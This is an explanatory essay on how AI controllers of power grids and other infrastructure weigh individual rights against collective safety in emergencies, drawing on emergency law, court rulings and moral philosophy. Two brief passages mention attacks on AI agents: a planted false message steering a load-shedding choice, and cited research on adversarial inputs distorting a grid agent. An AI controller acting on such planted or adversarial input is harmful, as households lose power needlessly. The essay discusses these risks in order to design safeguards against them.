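# How AI agents controlling infrastructure should weigh individual rights against collective safety in emergencies

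## What automated controllers decide in an emergency

Power grids, road networks, water systems and public-health services rely on controllers, which are automatic systems that act on infrastructure. A controller may be a small relay in a substation or an AI program with access to a whole region's equipment. It normally keeps voltages, flows or traffic queues within their limits. In an emergency, when there is too little electricity, road space or time for everyone, it can sometimes protect many people only by cutting off, delaying, confining or moving a few.

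Officials and engineers made such choices long before computers. Grid companies kept lists of the districts that would lose power first, and health officers ordered families to stay indoors. Automation changes when these choices are made and sometimes who or what makes them. A relay can act before a person has finished reading an alarm, and an AI agent can produce a plan that nobody considered beforehand.

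### Rights, interference and collective safety

A right is a claim that an authority must respect even when overriding it would suit everybody else. Infrastructure emergencies mostly affect the rights to life, liberty, movement, privacy, property and respect for the home. An interference with a right is any act that reduces what a person can do or have under it, whether or not the act violates the right. For example, confining a traveller who may be infected to a hotel room interferes with their liberty whether or not the law permits it, and courts then ask whether the measure was proportionate to its aim.

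Whether customers have consented to a cut in their power also matters. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade-press articles from 2026, describes Emerald AI software that utilities use to ask data centres to reduce their demand. Unlike households whose power is cut, the data centres agree the limits with the utility in advance, and they set minimums that protect their critical work.

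Collective safety means protecting life, health and essential services across a whole population. That population is made up of individuals, so protecting it also involves individual rights. If a street loses power so that a hospital patient's ventilator can keep running, both the patient and a person on that street who depends on an oxygen machine have a right to life.

Engineers use the word "safety" more narrowly. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies on the computers and devices that run physical equipment. In the guidance, "safety" means physical safety around systems that can harm people or property, such as dams, wastewater plants and automated vehicle traffic. A controller can be safe in that sense and still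 impose losses on the same neighbourhood every time.

### Relays, optimisers and agents

The simplest controller is a fixed device that acts at a set threshold. On an alternating-current grid, frequency falls when customers draw more power than generators supply. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid can collapse. An underfrequency relay guards against this by disconnecting a feeder, the power line that serves a group of customers, when the frequency drops below a set value. Deliberately disconnecting some users to keep the rest of the grid working is called load shedding, and these relays blacked out parts of Britain this way in August 2019. The relay has no information about the people on the feeder. Engineers chose the threshold and the feeder long before the event, so anyone who thinks the choice was unfair can challenge the documented decision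 and the people who made it.

An optimiser takes in measurements, runs them through a model of the network and searches for the action that best meets a stated objective while keeping everything within limits. Somebody has to write the priorities down as numbers first, and *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) shows one way to do it. Each load gets a criticality value between 0 and 1, so that a hospital can rank above offices and homes. The method then looks for a set of loads to disconnect that is big enough to close the gap between supply and demand, favouring those with low values. The values can also change during an outage, since a building that can manage ten minutes without power may not manage ten hours. People still make the trade-off, but they make it in the abstract, and few of them could say in advance which streets will lose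 power on a particular night, because that depends on the night's measurements.

An AI agent plans, uses tools and acts towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Many current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Such an agent can read a weather warning, a maintenance log or an email alongside the measurements, work out what they mean for its task and choose an action that nobody specified in advance.

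An invented example shows the difference. A grid must shed 80 megawatts (MW) at once, and its controller can choose among three feeders. Feeder A carries 50 MW and has a criticality value of 0.2, feeder B carries 50 MW with a value of 0.3, and feeder C carries 30 MW with a value of 0.4.

- Relays open A and B, because engineers put the relays there.
- An optimiser multiplies each feeder's load by its value and minimises the total. It opens A and C, which cost 10 + 12 = 22, against 25 for A and B and 27 for B and C.
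- An AI agent with the same cost formula also reads a message that a school on feeder A has just opened as a shelter for people on oxygen machines. It raises A's value from 0.2 to 0.9. The cost of A and C is now 57, so the agent opens B and C.

The agent may well be right, and it is the only one of the three controllers that took the people in the shelter into account. A fixed list from last year would cut them off. But the households on feeder B lose power because of a number, 0.9, that no person set or approved. If the message was false, or an attacker planted it, they lose power needlessly. People settle a relay's trade-off in advance, so they can also debate its fairness in advance, at a regulator's hearing or an engineering review. An agent can make a new trade-off during the event, when the people who bear it have had no chance to object.

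### What AI does on power grids in late 2026

Most of the AI that grid companies describe today forecasts, sorts or advises. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is adopting a Google weather model to predict demand. Its finance chief, quoted in Utility Dive, says an error of one degree can shift demand by about 100 MW, and emergency power to cover the gap can cost up to $100,000 an hour. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers better forecasts and real-time recommendations to operators. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is also working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities also use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first, though one expert told Wilden that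 most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read ...".

Agents now advise on live grid operations. The California grid operator, CAISO, uses several of them to review requests to take power plants and transmission lines out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that more than 700 new requests arrive each day from across much of the western United States and take analysts about 40 hours to review. Each night, the agents analyse over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. One agent also watches critical outages and alerts staff as conditions change. Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, and gives no error rate.

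Other tools divide the work the same way. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers one that ranks control-room alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and leaves full control with the operator.

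Research prototypes go further by taking actions themselves, but on simulated or laboratory grids. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that rearranges connections and adjusts power output on a benchmark network. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* reports that engineers are using a laboratory to test AI controls that hold voltage steady. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* presents agents meant to connect the separate simulation tools that grid engineers use. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

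In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents handle grid tasks. In one test, a language model that scheduled electric-car charging by itself left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as an agent that passed the arithmetic to a conventional solver. In another, an agent tried to repair simulated grids in which the failure of a component had pushed others past their limits. It fixed 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations by 52.3%, which is a real help to an engineer who has time to check the result but far short of what a system acting alone would need. Rojas and colleagues conclude that the language model should plan and explain, trusted software should compute, and a separate check should verify any number before it reaches the operator.

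*New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) documents a case of direct control by an optimiser, which the French grid operator RTE has built for zones of about ten substations. The optimiser runs in a closed loop: it measures, acts and measures again without waiting for an operator. It uses model predictive control. At each step, it predicts how the network will respond to possible actions, picks the cheapest sequence that stays within the limits, carries out the first action and then starts again.

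An earlier RTE plan, *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, describes a controller that sends orders to batteries and power plants every five seconds, directed by a slower scheduler. It combines battery use with cuts to renewable generation, an approach that *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (2018) tested in simulation. Any loss the controller imposes therefore falls on the owners of wind and solar plants, while households keep their power.

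Agents do not have that kind of trust yet. CISA and its partners advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can fabricate plausible data. They also warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of physical equipment, and that problems can escalate before operators notice. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The guidance is voluntary and a year old. Better models reduce the risk of fabricated data, but they do less to reduce the risk that a problem escalates before operators notice.

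In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI can handle the kinds of variation represented in its training data but becomes unpredictable in crises without precedent. They set out four modes of human oversight, including full automation, which they accept for stabilising a grid in milliseconds. They want people in command when a crisis calls for strategic trade-offs. They draw on crisis research and did not test a particular system, but their argument is hard to dismiss because large emergencies are rare and training data on them are thin. Deliberate attacks add to the risk. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers built adversarial programs that distorted a grid agent's output and pushed the grid away from its intended operation.

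Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act does not forbid fully automated operation, but it requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, with built-in limits, where relevant, that the systems cannot override.

Regulators do not fully know what utilities have installed. Utility Dive reports that in September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, noting that the extent of AI in their operations "remains unclear". Santee Cooper plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously but declined to say which ones. The evidence does not rule out that some utility lets an AI agent switch customers off.

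### Four test cases and the time each one allows

Load shedding cuts power to some users to keep the grid running. Most of them lose light and perhaps heat for an evening, but for someone on a ventilator at home, the cut involves the right to life. Relays have seconds to act. If a shortage lasts, operators use rotating outages, which are planned cuts that move from area to area over hours or days.

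A controller has minutes to decide whether to reroute traffic, either to send vehicles away from a fire, a flood or a blocked road, or to clear a route for ambulances. Rerouting restricts drivers' freedom of movement and brings noise, fumes and danger to residents of the streets that take the diverted traffic.

Quarantine enforcement confines people who may carry an infection, sometimes using phone tracking or electronic tags to check that they stay put. It affects the liberty and privacy of people who have done nothing wrong and may not be ill. Decisions take hours or days.

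Evacuation moves people out of danger and may bar them from returning. It interferes with people's homes, property and freedom of movement, but an order given too late can lead to deaths, especially among people who need help to leave. The time available ranges from minutes ahead of a fast wildfire to days before a hurricane.

In rough orders of magnitude, the cases compare as follows.

| Case | Time to decide | How long the loss lasts | What a person can do in that time |
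|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic load shedding | Seconds or less | Minutes to hours | Nothing; people must set the rule beforehand |
| Rotating outages | Minutes to hours | Hours per area, over hours or days | Choose the areas and change the order |
| Traffic rerouting | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Approve a plan or override it |
| Quarantine enforcement | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Examine an individual case |
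| Evacuation | Minutes to days | Hours to months | Issue, delay or narrow the order |

Grid engineers already sort their controllers by response time. In Parisot's scheme, protection devices work in milliseconds, zone controllers in seconds, and centralised optimisation over minutes to days. The same sorting helps in weighing rights, because it shows where speed alone justifies acting without human review. It does in automatic load shedding, and perhaps in the first minutes of a wildfire. A designer who wants a controller to confine people without human review needs a justification other than speed, such as a caseload too large for the available staff.

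## What emergency law allows and forbids

An AI controller may have good reason to act before a person can respond, but it has legal authority to do so only if someone entitled to grant that authority has already granted it. A designer therefore starts by finding out who may declare an emergency, what powers follow and when those powers end.

### Who may declare an emergency

Emergency statutes usually name the office that decides. In the United States, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Energy Department emergency powers over electricity supply. In May 2025 the department used them to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan available, shortly before its private owner, Consumers Energy, was due to close it. Michigan's regulator and MISO, a grid operator covering 15 states, had approved the closure after finding that replacement sources would keep supply reliable. Michigan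 and others went to court, where the government argued that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency exists, Canary Media reported.

In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled 3–0 against the department, according to Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026) in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*. Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, quotes the judges' objection that the department's definition of an emergency would encourage "frequent federal interventions" for which the law gives no basis. So the right office must declare the emergency, and the statute must cover the situation. Even then, the declaration brings only the powers that the statute attaches to it, so an order to keep a power plant available doesn't give anyone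 the right to disconnect homes.

Urgency does not transfer a decision from one office to another. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) concerned a law on hijacked aircraft. The constitution allowed only the whole federal cabinet to send the armed forces to a disaster that crossed state borders, but the law let the defence minister decide if the cabinet could not act in time. The Court held that urgency could not justify this. By the same reasoning, if the law gives a decision to a health officer, a controller cannot take it over when the officer is slow to answer unless the law itself allows it.

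### Ordinary limits and derogation

Human-rights treaties let governments limit many rights even in normal times, for reasons such as public safety or public health, so most emergency measures do not legally suspend anyone's rights. When police close a flooded road, for example, they rely on an exception already part of the right to free movement.

Derogation is a formal, temporary suspension of some of a state's human-rights obligations in a public emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights both allow it, but only when the emergency threatens the life of the nation. The state may take only the measures that the situation strictly requires, and these must be consistent with its other duties under international law. It must notify the other parties, through the UN under the Covenant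 and through the Council of Europe under the Convention. The Covenant also requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially and forbids measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

Few infrastructure emergencies call for derogation from human rights obligations. The Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, concluded in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) that the ordinary power to restrict rights such as freedom of movement is generally sufficient in natural catastrophes and major industrial accidents. The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar approach, according to its *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023). The Court first asks whether the ordinary limits on rights justify a measure, and it considers the derogation only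 if they do not.

A governor who declares a hurricane emergency has therefore not derogated from any treaty right. The declaration may release money and activate powers under local law, but every treaty right still applies in full, with its ordinary exceptions. An evacuation order or a power cut must be justified under those exceptions.

### Rights that no emergency suspends

Both treaties list rights from which a state may never derogate.

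| Right | Covenant | European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Yes, except for deaths from lawful acts of war |
| Freedom from torture and from inhuman or degrading treatment | Yes, including medical experiments without consent | Yes |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Yes | Yes |
| No punishment under a criminal law made after the act | Yes | Yes |
| No prison for failing to fulfil a contract | Yes | Not listed |
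| Recognition as a person before the law | Yes | Not listed |
| Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Yes | Not listed |

Separate protocols to the two treaties forbid states from suspending the abolition of the death penalty, and a European protocol also forbids suspending the rule against trying a person twice for the same offence. The Human Rights Committee considers that some other protections cannot be suspended either, and several of these matter for anyone who automates confinement. In its view, states must treat detainees humanely, may not detain people in secret, and must let a court decide without delay whether a detention is lawful. They must also keep an effective remedy available, although they may adjust how it works during the emergency.

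For most controllers, the right to life matters most. Article 2 of the European Convention allows the state to use lethal force only in a few situations, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. Saving electricity is not one of them, but a utility that cuts power is not using force against anyone. If a customer dies, the legal question is usually whether the authorities did enough to protect people they knew to be at risk. They still have that duty after an emergency is declared.

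### The Siracusa Principles

The treaties give little guidance on how to judge whether a measure is necessary. The *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions*, published as a UN Economic and Social Council document in 1985, is an expert reading of the Covenant and does not bind states by itself. In the early 1980s the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists was concerned that governments were using martial law and states of emergency as a pretext for repression, and its introductory note to the principles calls for a closer examination of when governments may limit or suspend rights.

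Under the Principles, any limit on a right must be based on a law that is already in force, clear, and accessible to everyone. The state may not use a more restrictive measure than the purpose requires. It bears the burden of justifying the measure, and the people affected must be able to challenge it. A derogation must also be no more severe, prolonged or geographically broad than strictly necessary. The legislature must review it promptly and periodically, and the state must end it as soon as it can.

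Two of these rules are difficult to apply to AI systems. If a utility keeps secret how critical its optimiser rates each site, the customers who lose power cannot know the rule that applied to them. Utilities have a fair reason for some secrecy, since a list of critical sites would help an attacker, but they could publish the categories and their ranking without the addresses.

The other rule, under the Siracusa Principles, is that a derogation must respond to an actual or imminent danger. Fear of a potential danger is not enough. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that a state need not wait for disaster before acting. A forecast that the grid will fail this evening could meet the imminence standard, but a small chance of a shortage next month would not.

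### The proportionality test on a power cut

Courts often use a proportionality test to decide whether a limit on a right is justified. Lepsius's *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* gives the German version, under which the measure must pursue a legitimate end and be suitable, necessary and appropriate.

In an invented example, a heatwave leaves a city 60 MW short of power from 5 pm to 9 pm, and the grid will collapse unless demand falls. A controller proposes to disconnect one district of 20,000 homes, which together use 60 MW, for all four hours.

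1. **Legitimate end.** Preventing a collapse protects life and public safety, so the proposal passes. It would fail if the real purpose were to spare the utility from buying expensive power.
2. **Suitability.** The cut has to help. The bar is low, and the German court asks only whether a measure might further its purpose. Still, if the real problem were an overloaded line on the other side of the city, darkening this district would achieve nothing.
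3. **Necessity.** No equally effective measure may do less harm. Suppose that factories have contracts to reduce demand by 36 MW when asked. The controller then needs only 24 MW from homes, which is 8,000 homes. Its original proposal fails.
4. **Appropriateness.** The remaining loss must be reasonable for the people who bear it. Four hours without cooling is a heavy burden in a heatwave, but most healthy households can bear it to save the whole city from a blackout. For someone whose oxygen machine has a 30-minute battery, the cut fails, unless the utility brings a larger battery or leaves that feeder connected.

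The controller could also rotate the cut, so that 32,000 homes lose power for one hour each instead of 8,000 for four. Both plans total 32,000 home-hours without power. The necessity step does not clearly settle which plan is better, because rotation helps some people by cutting power to others who would have kept it. Choosing between the plans requires a rule for distributing harm, and the legal theorist Robert Alexy's weight formula is one attempt to quantify this kind of balancing.

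The third step of the test is the most useful to a designer. A controller can search a list of alternatives far faster than a person and record why it rejected each one. But it can only consider the options someone has given it. If nobody had told it about the factory contracts, it would have found the district-wide cut necessary.

### The ruling on hijacked airliners

Proportionality lets a large enough benefit justify a serious harm. The 2006 German judgment limited that reasoning. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a hijacked light aircraft in 2003, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if attackers were about to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Six people who often flew challenged the provision before anyone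 had used it.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared void a law that let the military shoot down hijacked planes to save other people. It held that the constitution's division of powers bars the federal government from using military weapons against a domestic disaster. It also held that the law violated the right to life read together with human dignity, which the constitution makes inviolable. Passengers and crew on a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens to them, and the Court reasoned that if the state kills them to save others, it treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation.

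The Court also doubted that the minister would know enough. A pilots' association had explained that interceptors can see little of what happens on board, so that the hijackers' aims would generally remain speculative until the end. A cabin-crew union added that the situation could change within seconds. The judges then dealt with the main arguments in favour of the law:

- Some argued that passengers accept the risk when they board. The Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
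- To the argument that the passengers would die anyway, it replied that a life has the same protection however little of it remains. Nobody on the ground could be sure that they were doomed in any case.
- Others saw the passengers as part of the weapon, which the Court considered a denial of their humanity.
- It left open whether citizens might ever have to sacrifice themselves to save the state, because the Act dealt with crimes that did not threaten the state's existence.
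- The state does have a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means to do so.

The Court held, however, that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would be proportionate, because they create the danger and can end it by turning away. It still struck down the part of the provision covering such planes, because the federal parliament had no power to enact it.

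Lepsius welcomed the part on the division of powers but criticised the use of dignity. Because dignity allows no exceptions, it leaves nothing to weigh, and the ruling in effect denied parliament "the right to make tragic choices". Lepsius also complained that the Court barely mentioned the duty to protect people on the ground. This complaint is overstated, since the Court gave a reasoned answer on that point, and Ladiges, in *Comment*, accuses Lepsius of misreading the ruling in other respects too.

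*Hijacked Airplanes* makes a deeper criticism, that the people in the target area have a right to the state's protection, just as the passengers have a right not to be killed. On this view, if rights cannot settle the conflict, officials may save the greater number. The Court thought that a state does something worse by killing a few people than by letting many die. Its critics reply that the state owes protection to both groups and cannot avoid blame by doing nothing.

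Dorf on Law's *Defending the Indefensible* (2006) defends the result on other grounds. It argues that officials may have the power to act in such dire circumstances, but that no statute should authorise it beforehand and the official should have to face their own conscience and the consequences. A programmed rule is always an authorisation given beforehand, and software has no conscience. If the argument is right, a controller should not contain a rule for killing some people to save more, even if a minister might be forgiven for making the same choice.

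### Moving risk without killing

Most infrastructure controllers shift risk between people, and the Court did not ban that. It said the state must also protect people on the ground who might be killed by debris from a downed aircraft, but that this danger had to be weighed in each case and did not make the law invalid. A short blackout that slightly raises the risk to everyone in a district is closer to the danger from debris than to the killing of the passengers.

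Self-driving cars are a closer parallel, because they shift risk between road users whenever they brake or swerve. Germany passed a law allowing them in 2021. A report by its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by a former Constitutional Court judge, had laid the groundwork for the law. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes the law's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". The 2006 ruling evidently did not stop parliament from authorising machines that redistribute risk.

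The comparison with debris no longer holds when a known person is almost certain to die. Suppose a controller's records show that a patient on feeder B depends on a ventilator and has no backup. A utility that cut the feeder would have trouble arguing that it needed only the electricity, because the Court held that the state would be using the passengers even though the air force needed only to destroy the aircraft. Unlike the minister, the utility can usually avoid the death by keeping that feeder on, delivering a battery or moving the patient. A cautious designer would therefore forbid the controller from taking any action that is almost certain to kill an identified person, however large the benefit. A clause about interruptions in the customer's contract would not change this, because it would not count as consent to die.

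### How these duties reach private utilities

Human-rights treaties bind states, but many utilities are private companies. The treaties affect these companies indirectly, through the state's duty to protect people, including from harm by private parties. The state has wide discretion over how to do this, and for infrastructure it mostly relies on statutes, licences and regulators' orders. The utility turns those into operating procedures, which its engineers turn into software settings.

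The Campbell orders passed along such a chain. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) explains that the Energy Department addressed the orders to balancing authorities, which match supply and demand within an area, and reliability coordinators, which oversee wider regions. The department told them to "take all measures necessary" to keep the plants available. New York's order requiring utilities to list their uses of AI also affects software through a regulator.

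A duty can be lost at any step between the treaty and the software. A licence may require a utility to protect vulnerable customers while the utility's software uses last year's list of them. If the regulator never wrote the requirement down, the state may be breaching its treaty duties even though the company has broken no rule that a customer can enforce. Domestic rules are especially important for American utilities, because the United States declared when it ratified the Covenant that US courts cannot apply its main provisions directly. Before a utility gives a controller any power over customers, its lawyers should be able to trace that power to a specific legal provision.

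### Conditions a controller can check

Much of this law translates into checks that software can run before it acts.

| Condition | What the controller needs | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid declaration | The issuing office, the legal provision and a signature it can verify | Refuses emergency powers if the office is not on a list that the utility's lawyers maintain |
| Defined area and powers | A list of feeders, roads or districts, and of permitted actions | Blocks every action outside the list |
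| Expiry time | A date and an hour | Plans every measure to end by then, and asks early whether the authority will renew the order |
| Less restrictive options | A list of alternatives, with the expected effect of each | Records why each one was insufficient before it imposes the loss |

The area covered by emergency powers needs a hard boundary. When Turkey relied on a derogation for measures outside the territory named in it, the European Court of Human Rights held that the derogation did not apply there. An AI controller would make a similar mistake if it extended a service cut to the next district because that was efficient according to its model.

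Expiry needs more care, because ending an emergency order abruptly can do harm. If an order lapses at 9 pm while the grid is still short of power, reconnecting every home at once could cause the collapse the order was meant to prevent. The utility needs standing authority, separate from the emergency order, to keep the grid stable while it restores power in stages.

A relay that acts within a second leaves no time to check whether an emergency has been declared, so its authority has to come from ordinary law, through settings that a regulator or grid operator has approved in advance. The utility can check who approved the threshold, which feeders it covers, when the approval ends and what alternatives the engineers considered, both when it installs the relay and at each review.

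### When courts defer and emergencies last

Sceptics doubt that emergency law restrains governments much, and they have evidence. The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities "a wide margin of appreciation" in deciding whether an emergency exists. It has never expressly required emergencies to be temporary, and it accepted one in Northern Ireland that lasted many years. Governments also put emergency powers to new uses. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* (2026) describes a case in which French officials used emergency legislation passed after terrorist attacks to confine suspected violent protesters to their homes during a climate summit. A committee of the International Law Association found that states take emergency measures in more and more contexts, sometimes without declaring an emergency.

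The Campbell plant shows that an expiry date can fail to limit an emergency measure, because a new order can follow the old one. Rives (2026) reported that by May 2026 the plant had run for a year under four successive orders. Later orders described the emergency conditions as "likely to continue in subsequent years", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026). A controller that checked the first order for the right department, a named plant and an end date would have found all three and accepted an order that a court later found unlawful.

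But courts do not always defer. The former European Commission of Human Rights rejected the Greek military government's claim of an emergency after its 1967 coup. In 2021 the European Court rejected the emergency Armenia had declared over post-election demonstrations. The Court also applies a stricter test as a danger fades. In *The National Security Scam*, Farber (2026) sees American courts becoming more sceptical of emergency claims, and the Campbell ruling fits that view.

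But that ruling came about 16 months after the first order, and a four-hour blackout ends long before a judge can hear a challenge to it. Courts can discourage the next abuse and remedy some of the harm afterwards, but they can rarely stop a short measure in time. This is one reason to write tighter limits into the statutes themselves, as Somin (2026) urges for US presidential powers in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*.

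Software can help by ending an emergency by default unless officials act to prolong it. To keep renewal from becoming a formality, the controller can require new evidence each time and report the number of renewals to the regulator. It can also compare the claimed shortage with its own measurements. If the two differ, it should alert the operator and the regulator, who can take the matter to court. It should not reject a formally valid order based on its own reading of the data, because no law has given it the power to overrule officials.

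## Choosing a rule for weighing one person's harm against many

Emergency law rules out some measures, but it often leaves a controller to choose between two lawful ones that hurt different people. The controller then needs a rule for comparing the harms, and philosophers disagree about what that rule should be. An invented example shows how the choice of rule can change the decision.

A transmission line is carrying too much power, and a grid controller has to disconnect homes for four hours to relieve it. It has two options:

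- Option A cuts 2,000 homes close to the line. One resident depends on a ventilator and would face a 1% risk of death.
- Option B cuts 20,000 homes farther away, where each disconnected home relieves the line less. As far as the utility knows, nobody there needs electricity to stay alive.

### Adding up all the harm

The most familiar rule is to minimise total harm, which means converting every loss into a common unit and picking the option with the smallest sum. Suppose the utility values an hour without power at $10 per home and a life at $10 million. Option A costs $180,000, made up of $80,000 for the outage and $100,000 for a 1% risk that the ventilator user dies. Option B costs $800,000. The controller chooses A, and would do so until the ventilator user's risk reached 7.2%.

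A serious moral argument for adding up harms across people is that everybody's well-being matters equally, so sparing two people a given harm matters twice as much as sparing one. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, accepts this as one legitimate way of respecting people equally, though not the only one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, John Harsanyi argued that people agreeing on a social contract would choose utilitarianism, the theory that everyone should maximise total well-being.

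The usual objection to adding up harms is that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a case devised by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones, who works in a television transmitter room, is receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and the only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about 15 minutes. With enough viewers, a controller that adds up harms would not interrupt the match, which Steuwer thinks is clearly wrong.

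Option A raises the same worry. No household in B would lose more than an evening's light and heating, yet together those losses outweigh another person's chance of dying. The result also depends on the prices used. The same arithmetic would favour B if the utility valued an hour without power at less than about $1.39 per home.

### Leaving trivial harms out of the sum

Limited aggregation keeps the adding but restricts what goes into it. Voorhoeve's version, called Aggregate Relevant Claims, builds on work by Scanlon and Frances Kamm, among others. It works as follows:

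1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, and claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it.
4. The right option satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

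Voorhoeve considers a weaker claim relevant to a stronger one if the person who has it may put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. People may use their own resources to escape paraplegia rather than to save a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death, and enough cases of it can outweigh one death. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

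Voorhoeve considers only harms that are certain, so a designer has to extend the test to risks. The utility values four hours without power at $40 per household and a 1% risk of death at $100,000. To put avoiding the outage ahead of protecting the stranger, a household would have to count its own loss 2,500 times as heavily as the stranger's, which is surely more than morality permits. The controller therefore leaves the outages out of the sum and chooses B.

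It would do the same if B contained two million homes. A blackout on that scale would itself endanger lives, so this is less fanatical than it sounds. Voorhoeve similarly argues that most colds are trivial, but a few develop into life-threatening lung infections, and the people at risk of those have relevant claims.

Many people seem to share the judgments behind this rule. Voorhoeve cites an online survey in which 63.9% of 532 respondents said enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Only 4.1% said enough of either could, as utilitarianism implies. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence about the general public.

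Critics have found that the rule's recommendation can, oddly, depend on an option the rescuer never takes. Suppose that a lost finger is relevant when weighed against paraplegia but not against death. A rescuer who can prevent either a billion lost fingers or a thousand cases of paraplegia should, on Voorhoeve's assumptions, save the fingers. If the rescuer had a third option of saving one person from death, the fingers would no longer count, and the rescuer should prevent the paraplegia.

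Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. You may keep your spare room empty unless a friend you once promised it to asks for it, and even then you might still be right to give it to an asylum seeker instead. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart defends the approach against Joe Horton's related objection that merging two losing groups of claimants can turn them into winners. These replies are reasonable, but engineers should expect that a controller following this rule may switch from one plan to another because somebody added a third plan that it never uses.

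### Rights as limits on what anyone may do

The American philosopher Robert Nozick rejected summing harms and benefits across people. "There are only individual people, different individual people with their own individual lives," Nozick wrote in a passage quoted in LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argued that a person sacrificed for others gets nothing in return and has no other life. He therefore treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Under this rule, officials may not punish an innocent person to calm a mob, even if the mob would otherwise violate more people's rights. Essential Scholars (2022) traces this protection to people's capacity to shape their lives by a plan, which Nozick thought makes a meaningful life possible.

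It is less clear what such a constraint forbids on a power grid. Many philosophers in this tradition object above all to using a person as a means. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient for their organs does this, but someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one does not, because the five would survive even if the side track were empty. Option A resembles the trolley case, since disconnecting the feeder would relieve the line just as well if the ventilator user were away. The German ruling on hijacked airliners took a broader view of what counts as using people, but it concerned deliberate killing rather than a 1% risk.

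A designer who wants to protect the ventilator user therefore has to write a different constraint, such as a ban on exposing a known person to more than a 0.1% risk of death. Option A would break this rule, so the controller would choose B. But somebody has to choose the cut-off, and Tarsney notes in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that any particular cut-off seems arbitrary. He is discussing a similar proposal, that people may act if the probability of breaking a constraint is low enough. The cut-off can't be zero, because every power cut carries some risk and the controller could then never act.

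An absolute constraint holds even if keeping it leads to disaster. Nozick called such cases "moral catastrophes", and many philosophers respond to them with threshold deontology. On this view, a right holds until the consequences of respecting it become terrible enough, and beyond that point the right choice depends on consequences. The threshold may be fixed, or it may rise with the seriousness of the wrong. Leaving twenty thousand homes without power for an evening is not a catastrophe, so the constraint holds and the controller chooses B. If sparing the ventilator user meant a regional blackout that would probably kill dozens of people, the controller could cut A.

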